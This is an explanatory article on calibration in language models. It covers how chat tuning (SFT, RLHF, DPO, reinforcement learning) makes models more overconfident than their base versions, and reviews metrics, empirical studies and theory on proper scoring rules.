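# Why chat-tuned language models are more overconfident than the base models they come from

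## What calibration means and what chat tuning changes

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Developers first train it on a large amount of existing text, which produces a base model. They then train it further to answer as an assistant, which produces a chat-tuned model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers who compare the two on multiple-choice questions have mostly found that the base model's probabilities are close to how often its answers are right, while the chat-tuned model's probabilities are too high. There is little evidence on the newest systems. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6,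 and found dozens of benchmark scores but no calibration figures. The exception they named was the older GPT-4 report.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

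where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the right answer and $\hat{P}$ the model's confidence. The condition concerns groups of answers. A single answer is simply right or wrong, and nobody can call it calibrated on its own. Overconfidence means that average confidence lies above average accuracy, and underconfidence is the reverse.

Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, so a finite test will rarely contain many answers at exactly 0.83. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins of similar confidence, usually ten. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy on the vertical axis against its confidence on the horizontal. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal indicates overconfidence, because the model was right less often than its confidence implied, and a point above it indicates underconfidence. Guo and colleagues point out that the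 diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only four answers in a thousand.

The expected calibration error (ECE) deals with that by weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ the number that fall in bin $m$, and acc and conf are that bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, half of them at 90% confidence and half at 60%:

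| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.10. On a reliability diagram, one point would sit on the diagonal and the other well below it. Average confidence is 75% and average accuracy is 65%, so the model is overconfident by 10 points. This matches the ECE only because neither bin is underconfident. If the model had got 40 of the second fifty right, its average accuracy would also be 75%. It would no longer be overconfident on average, but its ECE would rise to 0.20, so a high ECE alone does not show that a model is overconfident.

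ECE values from different papers are also hard to compare, because the result depends on the choice of bins and some researchers change the formula. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) squares each bin's gap before averaging, which would turn the 0.10 above into 0.02.

The Brier score does without bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ in an answer and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

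$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. The model in the table scores 0.245. If it had put 70% on each of the first fifty answers, which is how often they were right, it would have scored 0.225, and no other single figure for those fifty does better. This makes the score a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what occurred, is another proper scoring rule. It is also the loss used in pretraining, so there is some reason to expect calibrated probabilities from a base model.

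### Calibrated and useless

If a model gives the same hundred answers, 65 of them right, and reports 65% confidence in every one, its ECE falls to zero. But those scores don't help a reader decide which answers to double-check, because they are all the same. In a simpler example from Tian and colleagues, a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and reports 50% confidence each time has a perfect ECE.

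Such a system lacks discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model in the table scores about 0.55, so its two levels of confidence carried only a little information. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. The flat 65% scores 0.2275, better than the original model's 0.245, because the original model's overconfidence hurt its score more than its slight discrimination helped. The corrected version scores 0.225, slightly better than the flat 65%.

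AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Lowering the 90% group to 70% fixes the calibration but leaves the AUROC at 0.55, because that group still ranks above the other. If an overconfident model's scores still put its answers in a useful order, a correction fitted afterwards may be enough to fix the calibration. Temperature scaling, for example, adjusts the probabilities with one fitted number, but rescaling cannot restore a useful order that has been lost.

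### Three things called a model's confidence

All these measures need a confidence score, which researchers obtain in at least three ways. The next three paragraphs use the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and correctly answers "Canberra". The numbers in them are invented.

Token confidence comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Say the model splits "Canberra" into two tokens and gives "Can" a probability of 0.50 and then "berra" 0.98. The probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.49. Because longer answers tend to have smaller products, many researchers use the geometric mean per token instead, which gives the same answer a score of 0.70. Multiple choice avoids this discrepancy by reducing the answer to a single letter. In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice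 Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) label the candidate answers with letters and measure only the probability of the letter.

Sampled-answer confidence is the fraction of replies that agree in meaning when a model answers the same question repeatedly, drawing its words at random according to their probabilities. If five of ten replies are "Canberra", three are "It's Canberra" and two are "Sydney", the confidence in Canberra is 0.80, even though the exact string "Canberra" had a probability of only 0.49.

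Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "95%". The model generates this figure as text, and nothing in that process forces the figure to match the 0.49 or the 0.80.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) distinguishes the probability of a wording from the probability of a meaning. In its example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The first two replies mean the same thing, so the model is 90% confident in that answer, even though no single wording has a probability above 0.5. To group real replies, the researchers run a smaller language model over each pair and count two replies as equivalent if each entails the other. This test agreed with their own hand labels 92.7% of the time on a set of trivia questions. They then add up the probabilities within each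 group. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes a later variant that counts the replies in each group instead, so it works on commercial models whose owners do not release token probabilities. Tian and colleagues counted replies this way, with ten samples per question. They also had models state their confidence by choosing from phrases such as "Almost certain" and "Likely", and converted the phrases into probabilities using a survey of 123 people.

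Sampled-answer confidence and stated confidence also differ on real questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), one of the few comparisons on a fairly recent commercial model, tests both on the same fifty graduate-level science questions, answered by gpt-4.1-mini. Agreement among samples correlated with correctness at 0.31 and stated confidence at 0.21, but stated confidence was better for choosing which answers to withhold. Fifty questions are too few to settle either ranking. On a set of competition mathematics problems, stated confidence averaged 0.92 and hardly varied, while the model got almost nothing right. This is weak evidence, because only 3 of the 50 cases yielded a readable number.

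Another weakness of token confidence is that it depends on the prompt as well as the model. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open chat-tuned models on four sets of questions, holding each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. They kept each model's chat template, the markers that divide a prompt into user and assistant turns. The average token score of the answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a short guess and a probability. Presumably a chat model given a bare question assigns much of its probability to longer replies. A claim that a model is overconfident is therefore incomplete without the type of confidence measured and the prompt used. Chatbot users see only the text, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress, so they can judge a model's confidence only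 by what it states, along with its hedges and refusals.

### From base model to chat-tuned model

In pretraining, the developer shows the model a text and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the log loss on each token given the tokens before it:

$$-\sum_{l} \log p_\theta(x_l \mid x_{<l})$$

Base models are trained on vast quantities of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a recent case in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and code along with the models. The base models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the main run, then on another 100 billion in "midtraining", a phase with more mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents. The loss function stayed the same throughout. The developers deliberately mixed some instructions and worked reasoning into the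 midtraining data to prepare the models for the later stages. Base models in the strict sense, trained only on ordinary text, are therefore becoming harder to find, and comparisons of models before and after chat tuning are a little less clean than they sound.

A base model predicts what people write, which can differ from what an assistant should answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers want a model to be aware of a misconception that half the population believes, but don't want it to assert that misconception in half of its replies. One such misconception might be that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The later training stages are meant to select the answers an assistant should give.

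Supervised instruction tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but trains the model on pairs of an instruction and a good answer, with the loss computed on the answer's tokens. To build OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write such answers and used about 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The loss on held-out examples got worse after the first pass over the data, but human ratings kept improving, so they trained for 16 passes and chose the final model by a quality score. Open datasets have since grown far larger. The one for OLMo 2 holds 939,344 prompts, by the count in *OLMo-Detect* (2026).

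Preference tuning uses judgements of which answer is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the original form, it takes two steps. Ouyang and colleagues first had labellers rank between four and nine replies to each of 33,000 prompts, and trained a reward model $r$ to score a preferred reply $y_w$ above a rejected one $y_l$, by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\bigr),$$

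where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 2, for instance, stands for an 88% chance that a labeller prefers the first reply. The labels are noisy, since two labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and they record what a person preferred, which may or may not be what was true. In the second step the model writes replies to another 31,000 prompts, with no human labels at all, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximise

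$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x, y)\bigr] - \beta\, \text{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr).$$

The first term is the average score from the reward model. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the output distribution $\pi_\theta$ moves away from that of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, here the model after SFT. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd replies that the reward model overrates.

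Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the model which maximises the expression above has an implied reward: $\beta$ times the log of how much more probable it makes a reply than the reference model does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels when one compares two replies to the same prompt. What remains is a score for each reply,

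$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which can take the place of $r$ in the reward model's loss. DPO therefore minimises

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\bigr).$$

Training on this loss raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. It uses a fixed set of pairs, so the model does not need to generate anything during training.

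Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the reward model with a rule. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) rewarded a mathematical solution if its final answer matched the known one and a program if it passed its tests, and added a reward of equal weight for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The reward did not depend on how confident the model was. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the algorithm compared each solution's reward with the group's average. If 4 of the 16 are right and all are correctly formatted, the algorithm pushes each right solution up about three times as strongly as it pushes each wrong one down. If all 16 earn the same reward, the rewards don't push the model in any direction. The KL penalty was very light, with a coefficient of 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference model with the latest version every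 400 steps.

Developers combine these stages differently. InstructGPT had SFT and then RLHF. DeepSeek trained its experimental R1-Zero on checkable answers directly from the base model. For R1, it alternated supervised training with reinforcement learning and used reward models for general requests only in the last 400 steps. The chat version of Olmo 3 went through SFT, DPO and training on checkable answers, in that order. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that it first had an extra round of SFT on long reasoning, which it shares with the reasoning version. Ettinger and colleagues published the chat model as it stood at the end of each stage, so anyone can measure its calibration before and after each stage.

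## How large the gap is and how it was measured

Researchers have mostly measured the gap using either the probability a model assigns to the letter of a multiple-choice option or the probabilities of the tokens in a short written answer. Written answers have produced much larger gaps, but also the figures that are hardest to trust.

### Multiple-choice questions

An influential early study from Anthropic, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), tested four base models ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable weights in the network). The questions came from several collections, including MMLU, which covers school, university and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench, a large pool of varied tasks. Each prompt listed the answer options beside letters, and the researchers took the probability the model gave each letter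 as its confidence in that option.

The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that play on common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five solved examples. It had no visible connection with accuracy across the BIG-Bench tasks, so good calibration was not limited to easy questions. Kadavath and colleagues stress that the prompt has to list the answer options before the model chooses. Otherwise, the model's probability is spread over different wordings of the same answer.

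They also ran what they call a quick experiment on a chat model that Anthropic had trained from the same base models with RLHF. Its calibration looked very poor, but a single change of temperature largely repaired it on three sets of questions. Temperature is a setting that flattens a model's probabilities when it is above 1 and sharpens them when it is below 1.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included the comparison that most people now cite. It has two reliability diagrams for GPT-4 on part of MMLU, one from before post-training (all training after pretraining) and one from after. The ECE printed on the diagrams rises about tenfold, from 0.007 to 0.074, for one model on one kind of question. OpenAI gave only these two end points, so the figure cannot show whether supervised tuning or RLHF caused the rise.

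An ECE of 0.074 is also not very large. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) better shows the range among finished models. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right 55% of the time. The comparison did not include a base model, so it cannot show how much of GPT-3.5's overconfidence came from chat tuning.

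### Changing the measure

Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, checked whether OpenAI's result held for open models. They compared base and chat versions from six families (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen) on five benchmarks, with no solved examples in the prompt. At first the results were mixed. ECE fell after chat tuning for OLMo-7B and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a short text, and for Llama-3-8B on the humanities part of MMLU. (The number in such names is the size in billions of parameters.)

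ECE uses only the model's confidence in its top-ranked option. Static calibration error (SCE) also includes its confidence in the other options. On the three combinations where ECE had fallen, SCE rose or barely changed.

The result also depended on the method used to calculate confidence. One method adds up the scores of all the tokens in each option, and with it SCE rose consistently. Another uses only the lowest-scoring token in each option, and with it SCE fell by 1% to 6% for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of practical common sense. The last method uses the probability of the option's letter, as Kadavath and colleagues did, and with it SCE rose for every model on every task.

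Oh and Hwang conclude that chat tuning consistently harms calibration "under stricter analysis conditions". Preferring letters is reasonable because the options in MMLU can be nearly identical strings, such as four masses that differ only in the exponent. But they write that they concentrated on SCE because it had risen consistently, which makes it weaker evidence of consistency. They also report percentage changes, which can look large for a model that starts with a small error. The order of the models is more informative, with OLMo-7B deteriorating most and Qwen2-72B least on every task. Oh and Hwang attribute this to differences in the data and methods of chat tuning.

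*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that handle both images and text on nine sets of questions, before and after fine-tuning, and found no consistent change in calibration. Fine-tuning a model to work with images differs from turning a base model into an assistant, so I would not treat this as evidence against the results above, but it suggests that further training alone need not harm calibration.

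### Short factual answers

The most detailed recent measurements come from a preprint, *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which put 22,267 factual questions to the base and chat versions of five open models. The questions came from TriviaQA, written by trivia enthusiasts, and PopQA, drawn from a database of facts about people, places and works, many of them obscure. The models answered in their own words, generating the most probable token at each step. Confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and a program marked an answer right if it contained any recognised name for the correct entity.

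The last column below, calculated from the published counts, shows what percentage of answers with at least 95% confidence were wrong. For a calibrated model, it should be no higher than 5%.

| Model | Accuracy, base → chat | ECE, base → chat | Wrong answers at 95%+ confidence | Share wrong at 95%+ confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% |
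| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% |

In one of these confident errors, the chat version of Qwen3-8B gave Saskatoon instead of Regina as the capital of Saskatchewan, with a confidence of 0.987. Confident errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get between ten and ten thousand views a month. The larger Qwen3 model was at least as prone to them as the smaller one.

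Huang and colleagues emphasise the number of confident errors, which rose by a factor of 10 to 35. That factor overstates the change in calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model will make more errors at 95% confidence if it gives more answers at that level. The chat version of Llama-3.1-8B made sixteen times as many of these errors as its base version, because it gave 3.9 times as many answers at 95% confidence and each was four times as likely to be wrong. Only the fourfold rise in the error rate reflects a change in calibration, but it is still large.

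### Weak points in these figures

Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in every pair, which widens the gap even if confidence doesn't change. If the chat models are overconfident at every level of confidence, as the published reliability diagrams suggest, the lost accuracy accounts for about 10 points of the 24-point rise in Llama-3.1-8B's ECE, and for roughly a fifth to two fifths of the rise across the five pairs.

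Some of that loss may come from the test itself. The prompts printed in the appendix gave the base models two solved examples before each question and gave the chat models none. In the main table, accuracy falls from 55.3% for the base Llama-3.1-8B to 45.6% for its chat version, but in another table of the same preprint, accuracy on the same questions rises from 32.1% to 42.8% on PopQA and from 48.6% to 62.1% on TriviaQA.

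The counts of confident errors are also inconsistent. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B makes 38 in the main table, 23 in the breakdown by question set and 63 in the comparison of training stages. For Qwen3-8B, the rise is 35-fold in the main table and tenfold in the comparison of prompts. Huang and colleagues do not explain these differences. Under the official chat templates, every count for these five models still shows at least a tenfold rise, so there is little doubt that confident errors increase, but I would not rely on any single figure for how much.

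The confidence score is another problem because it is a geometric mean of token probabilities, so extra words can raise it. In the earlier example, a model gave "Can" a probability of 0.50 and "berra" 0.98, for a score of 0.70. If a chat model also gives "Can" 0.50, but in a twenty-token sentence where every other token has a probability of 0.99, the score is 0.96, although the model is no more certain of the capital. Extra words can also lower the score if they have common alternatives, as "The official capital is" does. The instruction to give only the name should have limited the effect, but Huang and colleagues do not report answer lengths for the five main pairs.

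The errors seem to be real. Two annotators checked 500 confident errors by hand, without knowing which model had made them, and confirmed 493. The marking program therefore does not often reject correct answers given with high confidence. The check does not show whether the program marked the other answers equally accurately for base and chat models, which matters for both accuracy and ECE.

### Without the chat template

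Huang and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of the chat template and the changed weights. They counted wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence under three conditions: a base model with its two solved examples, the chat model with its template, and the chat model with only "Q:", the question and "A:".

| Model | Base | Chat, with template | Chat, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
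| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Even without the template, the chat models made between 4 and 14 times as many confident errors as their base models. Huang and colleagues infer that the weights account for most of the overconfidence, but their counts only partly support this. Removing the template eliminated about half of the increase in confident errors for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B, so by count the template matters more than the weights in two of the three models. The weights look more important when the increase is expressed as a ratio, since Llama-3-8B made 35 times as many confident errors as its base model with the template and still made six times as many without it.

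Huang and colleagues describe the third prompt as identical to the one for the base models, but the version in their appendix lacks the solved examples and the instruction to give only a name. Kadavath and colleagues found that solved examples affect confidence, so the missing examples may explain part of the remaining difference.

### Stage by stage

The developers of two chat models have released the intermediate versions as well as the final one, and Huang and colleagues ran the same questions through each. The cleaner case is Tülu 3, which starts from the Llama-3.1-8B base model and is trained with SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Its answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, so wordiness can explain little of any change in overconfidence. The last column is again calculated from the published percentages.

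| Version | Right at 95%+ confidence | Wrong at 95%+ confidence | Share wrong at 95%+ confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% of all questions | 0.28% (63) | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.16% (258) | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% (621) | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.83% (852) | 13% |

The model became more confident at every stage, and a growing share of that confidence was misplaced. Most of the answers that moved above 95% were right, though, so counting only the errors makes the change look worse than it was. Huang and colleagues do not report the ECE at each stage, which would have shown whether calibration deteriorated over the whole range of confidence or mainly at the top.

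The other case is Zephyr, made from Mistral-7B by SFT and then DPO. At a 95% confidence threshold, confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. Differences in answer length make these counts hard to compare. The base model's answers averaged about 3 tokens, the SFT version's about 10 when right and 13 when wrong, and the finished model's about 29 when right and 41 when wrong. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 80%, the SFT version made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341), so the apparent improvement after SFT depended on the threshold.

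To avoid the problem of length, they also measured the entropy of the first token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. Entropy fell at each stage in both models, from 3.6 to 1.9 overall for Tülu 3 and from 3.1 to 0.7 for Zephyr. This is convincing evidence of greater confidence in the answer for Tülu 3, where the first token is usually part of the answer. It is less convincing for Zephyr, because if a long reply opens with "The", low entropy at that point shows only that the opening word was predictable.

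Huang and colleagues also trained the chat version of Mistral-7B further with DPO, on 3,000 preference pairs. One pass raised the number of confident errors only slightly, from 1,615 to 1,630. After eight passes there were 2,409, and accuracy had dropped from 47.8% to 43.8%. Prolonged preference tuning can therefore make an already chat-tuned model more overconfident. These figures also need some caution, because the ECE after one pass is 0.282 in one table and 0.377 in another.

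### Asking the same question again

A confident error is more serious if the model repeats it when asked again, because a different answer would be a warning. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 confident errors from the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B and sampled ten new answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. Mistral-7B repeated the error 68% of the time and Qwen3-8B 72%. They gave the correct answer in only 7% and 6% of cases. At a temperature of 1.0, they still repeated the error 44% and 50% of the time.

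The experiment does not show that chat tuning made the answers more rigid, because a temperature below 1 makes any model repeat itself more and the experiment did not include the base models' confident errors. Huang and colleagues compare base and chat models on how well agreement between samples separates right answers from wrong. They report an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51, practically chance, for chat models. Their appendix gives similar figures for the two chat models, 0.535 and 0.516, but only for answers with at least 95% confidence. If the 0.51 is also limited to such answers, we can infer little from it about the chat models' answers as a whole, where agreement may be more useful.

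Token confidence did somewhat better than agreement within that confident group, with an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral-7B and 0.72 for Qwen3-8B. Withholding the least confident fifth of the answers above 95% raised accuracy on the rest only modestly, from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3-8B.

On a balanced set of confident errors and confident right answers, instructing the models to reply "I do not know" when unsure removed 75% of Qwen3-8B's errors but also 35% of its right answers. The instruction had little effect on Mistral-7B, removing 8% of its errors and 3% of its right answers.

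### Base models that are not calibrated

Base models give unreliable probabilities on some tasks. Kadavath and colleagues found this in the same models that did well on lettered questions. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and calibration became much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Giving the models twenty solved examples did not help. When asked whether a given answer was true or false, the largest model was well calibrated over most of the probability range but overconfident near 0 and 1.

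Models did even worse at judging their own answers. The researchers had a model answer an open question and then asked it whether that answer was true. Without solved examples in the prompt, the probability of "true" usually stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated, but with examples it became reasonably calibrated. When a base model is compared with a chat model, it may therefore look calibrated partly because the prompt suits it.

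More examples can also make calibration worse. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the original Llama base models with zero to eight solved examples. On Commonsense QA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the 30-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.048 with no examples, but it answered only 36% of the questions correctly. With eight examples it got 65% right, and its ECE rose to 0.289. That is higher than the 0.262 that Huang and colleagues report for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, although the two studies used different tasks and measured confidence differently.

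The examples on the reasoning tasks showed the model how to write an explanation before its answer. Once the model has written an argument for one option, it gives that option a high probability whether or not the argument is sound, which may be why its confidence rose faster than its accuracy. Calibration was better on some simpler tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic, where one example cut the model's ECE from 0.261 to 0.043 and raised its accuracy from 37% to 83%.

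Zhang and colleagues also compared the base models with three chat-tuned relatives, Alpaca, Vicuna and LLaMA2-Chat. All three were more accurate but less well calibrated than their base models, with the largest differences on reasoning tasks and for Vicuna. Because the gap appears even where chat tuning improves accuracy, the accuracy losses in Huang and colleagues' main table cannot fully explain it. On those reasoning tasks, however, the base model was already miscalibrated, and chat tuning increased the error.

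### Recent commercial models

There is little evidence on commercial models released after GPT-4. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini gave its answer a probability of exactly 1 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. Those probabilities are calibrated only if every one of those answers is correct. Neither figure comes with a base model for comparison, so they show how extreme a chat model's probabilities can be, but not how much chat tuning changed them.

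Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in developers' reports on the models of 2026, though they describe their review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. Outsiders cannot compare GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after chat tuning without access to the base models. The review also found no calibration figures for Qwen3 or Olmo 3, but outsiders can make the comparison for those models because the base versions are public. The newest models in any of the before-and-after comparisons above are the Qwen3 versions with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the systems most people use.

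## The training objective as the explanation

One explanation for the gap is that chat tuning changes what training optimises. Pretraining minimises log loss, which is lowest in expectation when the model gives every possible continuation its true probability. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward that usually depends only on the answer, not on the probability the model gave it. If this explanation is right, base models are calibrated because pretraining penalises miscalibration, and chat models become less calibrated because reinforcement learning usually doesn't. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls calibration a natural consequence of log loss and suggests that finished models depart from it because developers switch to reinforcement learning.

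### What each objective rewards

Take a set of questions on which a model's preferred answer is right 70% of the time, and suppose for simplicity that each question has only two possible answers. If the model gives its preferred answer a probability of $p$, its average log loss is

$$-0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln(1-p).$$

The table compares this loss with a reward of one point for each correct answer.

| Confidence | Loss when right | Loss when wrong | Average loss | Average reward |
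|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 | 0.70 |

The losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Raising the confidence from 0.70 to 0.95 lowers the loss by 0.31 on each right answer but raises it by 1.79 on each wrong one. With three wrong answers in ten, the average loss rises from 0.61 to 0.93. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives $p = 0.70$, the confidence with the lowest average loss. The reward is the same in every row.

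The last column assumes that the model always gives its preferred answer. If it samples its replies instead, $p$ also determines how often that answer appears, and the average reward rises with $p$. DPO's loss contains a logarithm, but it scores how well the model predicts which of two replies a person preferred, and a model can do well on that without giving any answer its true probability.

Training that rewards correct answers could therefore improve accuracy and still harm calibration. Consistent with this, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that, on average across six pairs of base and chat models, chat tuning raised accuracy but worsened both ECE and the Brier score.

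### Why a proper loss is not enough

The table shows which confidence is best, but not that training will reach it. Among all possible predictors, one that gives the true probabilities has the lowest proper loss. Real training searches only a limited family, such as networks of a given size, and stops at an approximate minimum. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that even the best member of a limited family can be badly calibrated.

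The example has a single input $x$ and two classes of equal size. In class 0, $x$ is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and in class 1 it is spread evenly between −1 and 3. Cases below −1 therefore all belong to class 0, cases above 1 all belong to class 1, and cases in between are equally likely to be either. Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of class 1. The true probability jumps at −1 and again at 1, but the curve can't follow these jumps, so the best fit rises steadily between them. At $x = 0.9$ it gives class 1 a probability of about 79% when the true figure is 50%, and at $x = 1.1$ it gives about 83% when the true figure is 100%.

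The same family of curves includes a flat line at 50%, which is perfectly calibrated because half of all cases belong to class 1. But its average log loss is 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the S-curve, so minimising log loss selects the miscalibrated S-curve.

The large image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were also poorly calibrated, although their developers had trained them to minimise log loss.

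### Corrections that would lower the loss

Błasiok and colleagues repair the argument by asking for less than a global minimum. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence on a group of questions and is right on 70% of them. A one-line program that replaced every 95% with 70% would cut the average log loss on that group by 0.32 nats, without using any information about the questions. More generally, if a loss is strictly proper (the true probability is its only minimum), a predictor $f$ is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function $\kappa$ of its output lowers the expected loss:

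$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(y, f(x))\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(y, \kappa(f(x)))\bigr] \quad \text{for every } \kappa.$$

To prove this, first suppose $f$ is calibrated, so the cases it gives probability $v$ turn out positive with frequency $v$. A proper loss is lowest when the prediction equals that frequency, so changing $v$ cannot lower it. If $f$ is miscalibrated, replacing each $v$ with the actual frequency lowers the loss. Błasiok and colleagues call this condition local optimality because a predictor can meet it and still be far from the global minimum, as the flat line at 50% is.

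A neural network could not represent every possible $\kappa$, however jagged. The main theorem therefore allows only gentle corrections, whose size changes no faster than the prediction itself. The post-processing gap (pGap) is the most that such a correction could take off the Brier score, and it bounds a smoothed measure of calibration error (smCE) from both sides:

$$\text{smCE}^2 \le \text{pGap} \le 2\,\text{smCE}.$$

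For example, if no gentle correction can lower the Brier score by more than 0.01, the smoothed calibration error is at most 0.1. Similar bounds hold for log loss when the correction adjusts the score that the network converts into a probability.

This explains why logistic regression fails. Bending the S-curve would lower its loss, but the result would no longer be a logistic curve, so the method cannot produce it. A deep network can represent a gentle correction with a few extra layers, but training may not find it. Błasiok and colleagues prove that exactly minimising a proper loss plus a small penalty for complexity gives a well-calibrated predictor, provided the family of predictors includes the corrected versions and a correction adds little complexity. They also offer a conjecture, which they call informal and speculative, that stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting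 a network's weights in small steps, would find such easy improvements by the end of training.

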